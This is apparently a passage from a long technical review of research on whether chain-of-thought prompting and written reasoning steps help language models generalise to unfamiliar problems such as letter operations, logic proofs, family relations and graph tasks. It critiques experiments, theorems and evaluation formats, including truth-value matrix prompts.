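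But fine-tuning may have caused the rigidity. It ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in one narrow format. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributes many such failures to fixed prompt templates. When Lin varied the instructions during fine-tuning, models handled new instructions well, and training on written steps helped them with harder problems. The 2024 test on families changed only the prompt, not the models' parameters. A closer parallel to that test would be to explain rotations and shifts in English and ask the original Qwen3-14B to perform them.

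### Fifteen examples in 100,000

The failures were also easy to repair. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination to the fine-tuning data, about 15 in every 100,000 were enough for the model to generalise to it quickly.

They regard this as a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems without giving the model any ability to reason abstractly. Each repair does cover only the combination it targets. But so few examples can't have taught the model to shift each string individually, so it must already have had most of what it needed, and perhaps lacked only evidence that one shift can follow another.

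### An upper bound on the error

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. If a model's loss on any problem lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test risk ≤ training risk + 2B × Δ + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Risk is average loss, and n is the number of training examples. The last term accounts for randomness in the training sample and shrinks as n grows. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no problems in common.

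Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so B = 1, and the model makes no errors in training. Ignoring the sampling term, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 20% at a distance of 0.1. At distances of 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 100%, which every model satisfies.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary when losses can't be negative, and without it the bound would remain informative up to a distance of 1. It would still be uninformative for the test on new combinations, where the distance is exactly 1 because no test problem could have occurred in training.

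An upper bound also can't show that a model will fail. It only limits how large the error can be, so a model that makes no errors satisfies it at any distance from the training data. The theorem also doesn't involve written steps, so it applies equally to models that answer directly.

In the repair experiment, mixing a share of 0.00015 of the test problems into the training data reduces the total variation distance from 1 to 0.99985. The bound barely changes, but the model goes from almost complete failure to rapid learning, so total variation distance did not determine its performance.

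The proof also has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a function chosen independently of the sample, but the model is trained on that sample.

Another theorem in the paper does predict that the chance of success falls exponentially as problems become more novel. But it assumes that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies that chance by a fixed factor below 1, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) start from different assumptions in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* and reach a more hopeful result, bounding the error on a whole chain by the errors on its individual steps.

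### Stacking blocks

The view is older than DataAlchemy, and some of the earlier evidence comes from prompting alone. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a planner rearranges blocks into given stacks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The planner only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order stated.

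The researchers wrote prompts ranging from very general to very specific and tested them all on 261 of these simple problems. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Steps for checking any kind of plan | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Steps for rearranging any set of blocks | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
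| Stacking examples without steps | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking examples with steps | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Written steps with stacking examples raised GPT-4's score by 50 points. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the tests went up to 20. Accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt the models had. The procedure is the same at every height, so accuracy should have dropped less if the models had learned it from the examples.

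Stechly and colleagues also conclude that only the most specific prompt gives anything like the full gain, but their figures don't support this. The method for rearranging any set of blocks, which is to put everything on the table and then build the stacks, gave GPT-4 most of the same improvement. It worked better than the specific prompt for Claude 3 Opus.

Three other tasks gave mixed results. In one, GPT-4 Turbo had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had either flipped it or left it alone. With written steps in its examples, it made no mistakes on problems of up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps (guessing would score 50%). Written steps clearly worked here on problems several times longer than those in earlier studies, though tracking one coin is a very simple task. In another task, joining the last letters of a list of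 words, accuracy with written steps fell to the level of direct answers on longer lists. The responses still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

In the last task, models had to simplify long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different one-step sums are possible under this rule, and each of the five models tested on them got all 118 right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that small errors can't have been accumulating, so the model must have failed to learn the procedure from the examples. But small errors could have accumulated in finding the innermost bracket or copying the rest of the expression, which the one-step sums don't test. GPT-4 made an error of this sort when it misread a parent's sex in the family problems.

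### Objections to the letter experiments

*Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, by the software engineer Goedecke, is a critical reply to Zhao and colleagues. Goedecke objects that rotating letters is computation, not reasoning, because it offers no choice between approaches and so no reason to back up and try another. Real reasoning models do this constantly, often after writing "wait". Goedecke also considers a model of about 600,000 parameters far too small to show anything about large ones, and points out that Zhao and colleagues never compare models with people, who also do badly outside their own fields.

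The distinction between computation and reasoning matters less for relational tasks. Working out who has a sister takes two look-ups per person and no change of plan, so a model that couldn't follow a fixed procedure on unfamiliar problems would fail at this task too. The comparison with people is relevant to whether models "really" reason, not to whether written steps improve their answers.

Even the largest models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch fail in the same way. But increasing a model's size doesn't make its training data richer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on four-letter strings still has only two operations in its training data.

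That lack of variety is probably the most serious problem. If the training data contains every pair except shift-shift, then when the first step is a shift, the second is always a rotation. The rule "after a shift, rotate" therefore fits the training data perfectly, just as "x has a sister if x has a mother" fitted the family of four.

Small models can do much better with more varied training data. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers (2023)*, the models learned chains of five functions written out step by step, with five options at each position (one of which was to do nothing), giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. Models trained on 30 to 100 of these chains handled the rest almost perfectly. Small size, invented symbols and learning from examples therefore do not inevitably cause failure on new combinations.

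Variety doesn't always remove the problem. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on combinations of 24 string operations. After fine-tuning on written solutions, their model scored 83% on three-operation combinations it had seen and 22% on new ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, raised the score on new combinations to 55%.

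Reinforcement learning also has limits, however. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), who include one of Zhao's co-authors, applied it in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* to models of about 45 million parameters trained on a near copy of the letter task. Models that had seen only repeated operations scored 0% on mixed pairs, both before and after reinforcement learning. The method makes rewarded answers more likely, so it has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a correct one. Including mixed pairs as 2.5% of the original training data raised the score to 75%. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning helped models solve longer chains of algebra problems only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.

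Pretrained models give conflicting results on new combinations. Sun and colleagues trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when a problem needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe (2025)*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to program simulations of moving objects through reinforcement learning. It then got 60% to 70% of unseen combinations fully right, up from almost none before the training, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. The study suggests merging pieces of program code is easier than devising a new line of reasoning.

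These findings favour a weaker version of the view, in which a model needs some practice at combining steps, but not necessarily in the exact combination tested. The letter experiments are limited as evidence about prompting because all of Zhao and colleagues' models learned to write steps, and the paper doesn't compare them with models trained to answer directly. Its scores show that written steps often fail on unfamiliar problems, but not whether answering directly would have worked better.

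The view is even harder to apply to commercial models because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders can't measure how close a problem is to the training data. If GPT-4 identified uncles correctly in a family of ten but not in a family of twenty, a supporter could say that only the smaller problem was close to its training data. The view can be tested only if someone specifies in advance which problems count as close.

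## The view that written steps carry over to new problems

The opposing view is that a model can solve a problem unlike any it has seen if it can already do each step. A model that can find mothers and uncles should be able to find a maternal great-uncle by writing down the mother and then looking for her uncle. On this view, GPT-4 gained so much on IsUncle because the written steps broke a hard question into easy look-ups, and steps should keep helping on new problems as long as the look-ups stay easy.

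### Longer names and more coin flips

The paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting contains evidence that written steps carry over to longer problems. Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM models exemplars that join the last letters of a two-word name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn", and then tested them on names of three and four words. With standard prompting, the largest model (540 billion parameters) got almost none of the longer names right. When the exemplars included written steps, it got 94.8% of the three-word names and 63.0% of the four-word names right.

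They also used the coin task that Stechly and colleagues later extended to dozens of flips. The prompts for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM contained examples with two people. With written steps, the model scored 91.0% on problems with three people and 72.4% on problems with four. With standard prompting, it scored 43.9% and 38.3%, both worse than guessing.

The steps might have helped only because longer answers give a model more computation. To check, the researchers had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots in place of the steps. On two-word names it scored 7.2% with dots, compared with 5.8% with standard prompting and 77.5% with real steps. When it wrote the steps after the answer, it scored 0%. The model needed to write useful intermediate results before it answered.

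The wording of the steps also mattered. Three of the researchers each wrote a set of exemplars for the coin task, and LaMDA scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4% with the three sets. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write steps that worked, but a third wrote steps that let the model solve it perfectly. A poor score with one set of steps is therefore weak evidence that written steps can't help. This caveat applies to the 2024 family experiment, which used a single worked exemplar per task.

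### Proofs about wumpuses

Joining one more letter repeats a step that the exemplars already show. In 2023, Saparov, Pang and colleagues tried several harder kinds of transfer in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*. They generated logic problems about invented creatures such as wumpuses and tumpuses, so models couldn't rely on facts about real animals. Most prompts contained eight exemplars with full proofs, and each experiment had 100 trials. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 540B, Meta's LLaMA 65B and Google's FLAN-T5 11B. A program translated every sentence of a model's proof into logic and accepted the proof only if valid steps led from the given facts to the conclusion.

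The problems draw on six rules of deduction. With the simplest, "Alex is a cat" and "all cats are carnivores" imply that Alex is a carnivore. In a proof by cases, the solver starts from "Alex is a cat or a dog", assumes each in turn, and shows that Alex is warm-blooded either way. In a proof by contradiction, the solver assumes the opposite of the claim and derives something impossible.

Models generally combined rules well, even though each exemplar showed only one rule and the test problem needed two, three or four kinds of rule in a single proof. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, they did about as well as when the exemplars were themselves combined proofs. PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes did better with the simpler exemplars. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trouble when a proof mixed four kinds of rule. Similar scores don't always mean success, though, because a model can fail with both sets of exemplars,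 and FLAN-T5 never learned most of the rules.

When the example proofs in the prompt had two steps, accuracy fell as the test proofs grew to five steps. In most cases, accuracy also fell when the examples were the same length as the test proofs, so much of the loss came from longer proofs being harder rather than unfamiliar. The 2024 family experiment did not include this comparison.

Some rules didn't carry over at all. Models could join facts with "and" or "or" without being shown an example of the rule, but none could produce a proof by cases or by contradiction without one. GPT-3.5 did reach the right conclusion on the contradiction problems by using modus tollens instead. Given that all dogs are mammals and that Alex is not a mammal, it concluded directly that Alex is not a dog. Proof by cases has no such substitute, and in one failed attempt GPT-3.5 started from "Max is a tumpus or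 a rompus or a lempus" and simply asserted that Max is a tumpus.

Both of the missing rules require the model to suppose something temporarily. Working out who someone's uncle is doesn't require that, so these failures are weak evidence about family problems. The study always prompted the models for written proofs, so their successes don't show how much better they did than if they had answered directly.

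### Gains on symbolic tasks in 2024

Many other studies did make that comparison. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers from 110 papers. Written steps helped most on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin or finding the shortest path through a graph, where the average gain was 14.2 points. The gains averaged 12.3 points in maths and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9, while on all other tasks it rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. These averages mix familiar and unfamiliar problems, so they don't measure how well written steps carry over to new ones.

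In their own tests, Sprague and colleagues separated making a plan from carrying it out. Models first translated each problem into a short program or a set of logical formulas, then either answered at once, worked through the plan in written steps, or passed it to a solver, a separate program that worked out the answer mechanically. Answering at once from the plan did not account for most of the gain on many of the datasets. Working through the plan in written steps did much better, and using the solver did better still in most settings.

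For HasSister, the plan is the rule, and carrying it out means searching for a mother and daughter who satisfy the rule. Based on this evidence, written steps should mostly help with the search. Someone who can translate a family's facts into logic and run a solver has little reason to have a language model do the search in words.

### How much a model can do in one pass

A language model may need written steps even to carry out a plan it already has. It produces one token at a time, each from one pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process many items in parallel, but it can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in a row. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process without adding any layers. Writing down an intermediate result gets around the limit because the next pass can use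 that result and continue from there.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this argument precise for transformers, the kind of network behind almost all large language models. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly decide whether a path connects one point to another in graphs of every size with one-way links, unless it writes intermediate steps before answering. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for graphs with two-way links, again assuming a common conjecture.

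The number of written steps also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length is still too few for directed graphs, while a number proportional to the square of the input length is enough. For an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, that means about 10 steps versus a million. The larger figure assumes that the transformer imitates a general-purpose computer, so a direct search may need far fewer steps.

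All of this concerns graphs that can grow without limit. A model can also cover long paths quickly by doubling. It first finds points two links apart, then uses those results to find points four links apart, then eight, and so on, so ten doublings cover paths of 1,024 links. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cite proofs that connectivity needs only as many layers as the logarithm of the graph's size.

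The tasks in the 2024 experiment are much smaller than that. The paths in 4-Connectivity take two doublings and those in 6-Connectivity take three, however many points the graph has. Finding an uncle also takes a fixed number of look-ups. So the theory doesn't imply that GPT-4 needed written steps for any of the nine tasks. It may have needed them anyway, since a model with enough layers for a method may not have learned it in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* cites earlier findings that leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, but that transformers have more difficulty learning the task as graphs get larger.

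Where a task does require long serial work, experiments match the theory closely. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, used a task that amounts to reading a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and giving their combined effect. With 60 possible answers, chance accuracy is 1.7%. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without steps did well on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed on long ones. Those with more layers could handle longer sequences before this happened.

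He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, which lowered accuracy on two maths benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. This is compatible with the finding that many individual steps have little effect on the answer, because a chain can contain many redundant steps and still be necessary as a whole.

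### Adding up the errors

A model may need written steps and still write the wrong ones when a problem is new. Liang and colleagues address this in their paper of November 2026. They assume that a model has learned single steps but has never seen the whole task, either as a worked solution or as a question with its answer. In their illustration, a model translates English into German after learning to translate English into French and French into German. Their main theorem limits the risk, or average loss, on the whole task:

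risk on the whole task ≤ (B × k / ln 2) × (risk of step 1 + risk of step 2 + … + risk of step T).

T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens the model writes in each step, and B is the largest possible loss. The factor in front of the sum doesn't contain T, so a longer chain raises the limit only by adding terms to the sum.

The proof considers the chain up to its first mistake. Until then, everything the model has written matches the correct solution, so its input is the same kind of text it was trained on. The chance that the first mistake comes at step 7, for example, is therefore no greater than the model's ordinary error rate on step 7. The chance of any mistake is at most the sum of these error rates over all the steps. The factor in front converts between mistakes and loss. A model that picks a wrong token must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so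 its loss is at least ln 2 on that token, or (ln 2)/k averaged over the step.

If a model gets each familiar step wrong 0.5% of the time and a new problem takes 20 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 20 × 0.5% = 10%, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. With 200 steps, the upper limit rises to 100% and so guarantees nothing, while about 63% of chains would contain a mistake if mistakes were independent. To keep the limit at 10% over 200 steps, the error rate per step would have to fall tenfold, to 0.05%.

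The actual failure rate can be lower, because a model may correct a mistake or make one that doesn't affect the answer. But Liang and colleagues also construct a task in which every mistake persists to the end, so no general theorem based only on the steps' error rates could guarantee that the total grows more slowly.

The guarantee is very loose when expressed as loss. If each step has ten tokens and B is 4.6, the loss when the right token gets a probability of 1%, the factor in front is about 66. The theorem is more useful for showing how errors build up than for predicting a score. It compares training and test one step at a time, so it also gives a limit for new combinations, where Zhao and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing.

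With n training examples of each of the T steps, the part of the limit that comes from having limited data grows in proportion to √(T/n). If n stays the same, a chain four times as long only doubles this part. This result depends on one model learning all the steps, which lets it pool what it learns from them. If the total number of examples is fixed and has to cover more steps, this part grows in proportion to T.

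### Chains of up to nine operations

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings of Greek letters. The model had to reverse a string, swap paired letters, double every letter, remove consecutive repeats, or move the first letter to the end. Each training set contained about 5,000 operations, presented as single operations or short chains. The table shows accuracy on 500 new chains of each length, averaged over three training runs.

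| Training problems | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One operation | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three operations | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three operations | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three or five operations | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
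| Three or five operations | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

The letter experiments in DataAlchemy lacked this comparison with direct answers. The first two rows are the fairest part of it because both models trained on problems with one operation. In longer training problems, written steps give the model extra intermediate results to learn from, but a problem with one operation has none, so both models learned from almost the same information. On chains of three operations, which neither model had seen, the model that wrote steps scored 91.8% and the one that answered directly scored 10.9%.

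The model could also use an operation in a chain after training on it only by itself. In these further experiments, the other four operations also appeared in training in chains of three and five. With written steps, accuracy on chains of nine ranged from 66.7% when the isolated operation was doubling to 87.1% when it was reversal. Without steps, accuracy for reversal was 5.5%. If the test chains use the operations at random, about 13% of those with nine operations don't contain the isolated one, far too few to explain the high scores.

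Zhao and colleagues' models, including their fine-tuned Qwen3, failed on almost every new pair of operations. Two differences in training may explain why Liang and colleagues' model did better. Liang and colleagues used a few thousand examples, not millions, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the model probably kept more of its general ability. Their written steps also list the remaining operations.

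The researchers obtained weaker evidence from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fine-tuning on 30,000 worked solutions raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 2.5% to 39.1% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 64.4% to 79.2%. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised Llama2-7B only to 8.2% and lowered Qwen2.5-3B to 19.4%. The researchers then chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. Accuracy stayed within about three percentage points for Llama2-7B and one for Qwen2.5-3B. But the training problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K, so the differences may have been too small to test whether written steps carry over to new problems.

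### Keeping a complete record

The theorem requires each step to be familiar and the written record to contain everything the next step depends on. Liang and colleagues tested the second condition by removing the list of remaining operations and the current input from the written steps. Average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on chains of seven operations, but only from 96.9% to 95.6% on chains of three.

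The question still listed every operation, so the model could have worked out how far it had got. The drop therefore shows that restating the position makes long chains more reliable, but not that restating it is necessary. Losing track of the position may also explain the misordered letters in Stechly and colleagues' letter-joining task.

Family-relation problems need only a short written record. The facts stay in the prompt, so "P1 is P2's mother" is enough for a model to continue to the next look-up. A graph search needs a record that also shows which points the model has reached and which of those it has yet to explore. An exemplar that lists only the successful path omits this information.

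### When the steps themselves change

The condition that each step is familiar is harder to meet. Liang and colleagues extend their theorem to steps that differ between training and test by adding a term for each one:

gap at step i = the largest difference, over all the models that training could produce, between the risk of step i in the test and its risk in training.

The upper limit on the chain's error adds the T gaps to the T step risks. Both sums grow with the number of steps, so a small change in each step can ruin a long solution. In the earlier example, if the error rate per step rises from 0.5% in training to 2% in the test, the limit for 20 steps rises from 10% to 40%. At the 2% rate, if mistakes were independent, 33% of the chains would contain at least one.

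Something like this seems to have happened in the Greek-letter experiment. The model trained on chains of three got 99.3% of them right. If each operation had stayed equally reliable, accuracy on chains of nine, which are three times as long, would have been 0.993 cubed, or about 98%. It was 79.3%. One likely reason is that doubling every letter doubles the string's length, so a long chain can produce strings far longer than any in training. PaLM's results on names show the same pattern. It scored 94.8% on three words, so it would have scored about 93% on four if each word were equally easy, but it scored 63.0%.

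Moving from a family of ten to a family of twenty adds pairs to check and also changes the steps, because each look-up covers a longer list of facts. Rough arithmetic suggests that the longer look-ups hurt GPT-4 more on IsUncle than the extra pairs did. The arithmetic assumes that GPT-4 judged every pair separately, and that 4 of the 90 pairs in the smaller family and 12 of the 380 in the larger one were uncle pairs. An error rate of 0.3% per pair would then give an F1 score of about 97% in the smaller family, close to what GPT-4 scored with written steps, and about 95% in the larger one. GPT-4 scored 16.35% in the larger family, which would take an error rate of about 24% per pair.

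Having more pairs to check can't explain a drop that large. Either the individual look-ups became much less reliable, or GPT-4 stopped searching after finding a few uncles. The theorem doesn't cover either case, so the result doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that a change in family size can easily break the condition that steps stay familiar. Scoring single look-ups in families of both sizes would have shown which explanation was right.

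## The view that writing out truth values helps

A third view is that models reason poorly because the problems are written in ordinary language. Sentences are easy to misread, and a list of facts in English usually mentions only what is true. In one of the 2024 uncle problems, for example, GPT-4 mistook a mother for a father. On this view, a model should reason better in a notation that has one meaning and leaves nothing out. Some researchers use truth-value prompting, which gives the facts as matrices. Others leave the facts in English and have the model, or a separate program, reason with truth tables or logical formulas.

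### Grids of facts and tables of cases

The case for matrices is that they also record what is false. To decide from a list of sentences whether a point has exactly two links, a model has to search the whole list to rule out a third. In a matrix, it only has to read the point's row, where every missing link appears as a 0.

A truth table lists possibilities instead of facts. Suppose Alex is a cat or a dog, and all cats and dogs are warm-blooded. The statements "Alex is a cat", "Alex is a dog" and "Alex is warm-blooded" can each be true or false, which gives eight cases.

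| Alex is a cat | Alex is a dog | Alex is warm-blooded | Premise that rules the case out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | None |
| True | True | False | Cats are warm-blooded |
| True | False | True | None |
| True | False | False | Cats are warm-blooded |
| False | True | True | None |
| False | True | False | Dogs are warm-blooded |
| False | False | True | Alex is a cat or a dog |
| False | False | False | Alex is a cat or a dog |

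Alex is warm-blooded in all three remaining cases, so the conclusion follows. If it were false in all three, it would contradict the premises, and if it were true in some and false in others, the answer would be "uncertain". Crossing out rows replaces a proof by cases, which none of the models in the wumpus experiments could produce without an example. The drawback is that each extra statement doubles the table, so 20 statements need more than a million rows.

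A truth table adds very little on the family and graph problems. Under the closed-world assumption, the facts determine every basic relation, so only one row of the table is consistent with them, and the matrices already contain that row. Truth tables should help mainly when the premises leave something undetermined, such as whether Alex is a cat or a dog.

### Families and graphs as matrices

Li and colleagues tested truth-value prompts on the same nine tasks as their other prompts, writing the matrices as Python lists. Only GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced scores. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score, in percent, with standard prompting, then with matrices.

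| Task | Entries in the answer at n = 20 | GPT-4 Turbo, n = 10 | GPT-4 Turbo, n = 20 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HasFather | 20 | 100.00 → 79.17 | 99.17 → 76.99 | 77.30 → 47.57 |
| HasSister | 20 | 74.17 → 47.06 | 81.41 → 50.49 | 46.89 → 38.41 |
| IsGrandparent | 400 | 57.00 → 9.52 | 35.42 → missing | 32.37 → 6.62 |
| IsUncle | 400 | 26.67 → 6.67 | 17.08 → missing | 2.86 → 0.00 |
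| IsMGUncle | 400 | 10.00 → 0.00 | 10.00 → missing | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| 4-Connectivity | 400 | 62.43 → 60.76 | 11.77 → missing | 44.25 → 53.35 |
| 6-Connectivity | 400 | 63.01 → 65.77 | 1.43 → missing | 25.67 → 51.67 |
| 1-Outdegree | 20 | 100.00 → 98.90 | 100.00 → 99.19 | 3.33 → 50.05 |
| 2-Outdegree | 20 | 88.57 → 100.00 | 86.59 → 95.31 | 6.67 → 42.65 |

Matrices lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on every family task at n = 10, by 25 points on average. Its average on the four graph tasks rose by 3 points, mostly because of 2-Outdegree, where it gained 11 points at n = 10 and 9 at n = 20. Each of those gains equals about one problem in ten, so they could be due to chance. Chain-of-thought prompting in sentences also reached 100% on 2-Outdegree at n = 10.

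The researchers attribute the split to pretraining data, which contain far more about families in ordinary language than in truth values. This fits the results but doesn't explain all of them. A model can answer HasFather from a matrix by checking whether a person's row in IsFather contains a 1, and 2-Outdegree by checking whether a point's row contains exactly two 1s. The second check is slightly harder, yet GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on it at n = 10 and only 79% on HasFather.

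A family comes with four matrices and a graph with only one, so for families the model first has to pick the right matrix out of a much longer prompt. The paper shows labelled matrices in an illustration but doesn't print a full truth-value prompt. If the prompts left out labels such as "IsFather", the model also had to work out from the exemplars what the question was.

Some of the scores may not reflect any reasoning. A model that answers 1 everywhere gets an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of entries whose correct value is 1. If two thirds of the people in the test families had a father on record, that model would score 80% on HasFather, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo. If half the pairs of points were connected, it would score 67% on the connectivity tasks, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 61% and 66%. Li and colleagues don't report these shares.

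The same problem affects GPT-3.5 Turbo's large gains on the Outdegree tasks. The matrix format requires an answer for every point, and if a third of the points qualified, answering 1 for all of them would score 50%. In the sentence format, a model that names a few wrong points scores close to zero. GPT-4 Turbo's near-perfect Outdegree scores are the only ones in the table that clearly show a model reading matrices well.

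### Where the results are missing

Li and colleagues mark a result as missing if the model couldn't generate the complete output array. For GPT-4 Turbo at n = 20, results are missing for all five tasks whose answer is a 20-by-20 table. The four tasks whose answer is a list of 20 entries all have scores, including HasSister, which takes two look-ups per person. The missing tasks include both family and graph problems, so the length of the answer predicts the gaps better than the subject does.

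According to the paper, the correct answers fit within every model's maximum output length, so GPT-4 Turbo had room for the full table. A table of 400 entries takes roughly 800 tokens if each digit and comma is one token. The model may have abbreviated the table or miscounted its rows.

The experiment therefore provides very little evidence on whether matrices help with larger problems. That evidence comes from one model and four tasks, and on those tasks problem size hardly affected scores with either kind of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's matrix scores changed by less than 5 points between n = 10 and n = 20.

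The researchers omit GPT-4 and both Llama 2 models from the table because all of their results were missing, which they attribute to small context windows. For GPT-4 on family tasks, this explanation is consistent with the length of the prompts. A family of ten takes four matrices of 100 entries, plus another 100 for the answer if the question is about pairs. If the truth-value prompts had ten exemplars, like the standard ones, the exemplars alone contained 5,000 entries for a question about pairs, or about 10,000 tokens, which is more than GPT-4's window of 8,192.

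Graph prompts are much shorter because each graph has only one matrix. For 1-Outdegree, ten exemplars take 1,100 entries and a new graph of twenty points takes 400 more, for a total of about 3,000 tokens, well within GPT-4's limit. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a window of 16,385 tokens, twice as large as GPT-4's, but still has no scores at n = 20, even where the answer was a list of 20 entries. Every exemplar answer for those tasks had ten entries, so perhaps the model kept writing ten entries, just as the models trained on four-letter strings kept writing four letters. The paper doesn't include the failed outputs needed to check this.

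### Other ways to write down a graph

A graph can be presented in many ways besides a matrix, and the choice can matter as much as the style of prompting. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) compared nine formats, none of them a matrix, on PaLM 62B, a Google model from 2022. Their "adjacency" format lists links as pairs of numbers, such as (0, 1). Another, "incident", groups the links by point, as in "node 0 is connected to nodes 1 and 2". In a third, the points have first names and the links are friendships.

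The table gives accuracy on two tasks. All the prompts contained exemplars, with steps only in the chain-of-thought prompts.

| Format | Count a point's links, standard → chain-of-thought | List the points it is linked to, standard → chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers | 15.4% → 71.2% | 22.2% → 22.4% |
| Links grouped by point | 33.6% → 75.0% | 36.6% → 30.2% |
| Named friends | 12.2% → 14.6% | 6.4% → 9.6% |

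Chain-of-thought prompting raised counting accuracy by 56 points when the graph was written as a list of number pairs and by 2 points when it was described as a group of friends. A researcher who tried only one format could have concluded that the prompting works very well here or that it does almost nothing, depending on the format. The results for listing a point's links are odd, since a model normally has to find the links before it can count them. The form of the exemplars or the scoring may explain part of that gap.

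Grouping links by point had its largest effect without exemplars, when the model listed a point's neighbours correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for number pairs. Both formats number the points, so the names can't explain the difference. The cause of the difference between numbers and friends is less clear, because both the names and the wording changed. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), which tests seven formats for large databases of linked facts, reports the same problem in its own design.

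Fatemi and colleagues also found direct support for the idea that sentences make it hard to tell what is false. When they asked which points were *not* linked to a given point, the model was right 0.5% of the time without exemplars and close to 0% with any other prompt. They attribute this to the formats, which list the links that exist and leave the missing ones implicit. A matrix shows both, so it would have been the natural format to test next.

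In one of their experiments, the test graphs were out of distribution because they came from a different random generator than the exemplars and so had different shapes. The researchers conclude that such exemplars with steps help on most tasks. Compared with prompts that had no exemplars, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 29.6% on counting links and from 23.0% to 31.7% on counting points. It rose by one percentage point or less on two other tasks. It fell from 49.1% to 40.4% on whether two points are linked and from 75.2% to 59.5% on whether a graph contains a loop. These results are mixed, and they don't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of having exemplars.

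*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct newer test of matrices. It tested six open models on 49 graph tasks, with 100 graphs per task, and varied the format in which the graphs were written. The models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, two sizes of G1 (a version of Qwen trained on graph problems) and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Sorted lists of links gave about the same accuracy as the benchmark's own lists. Lists grouped by point changed the results on some tasks and lowered accuracy most when models had to count all the links in a graph. Matrices often lowered accuracy considerably.

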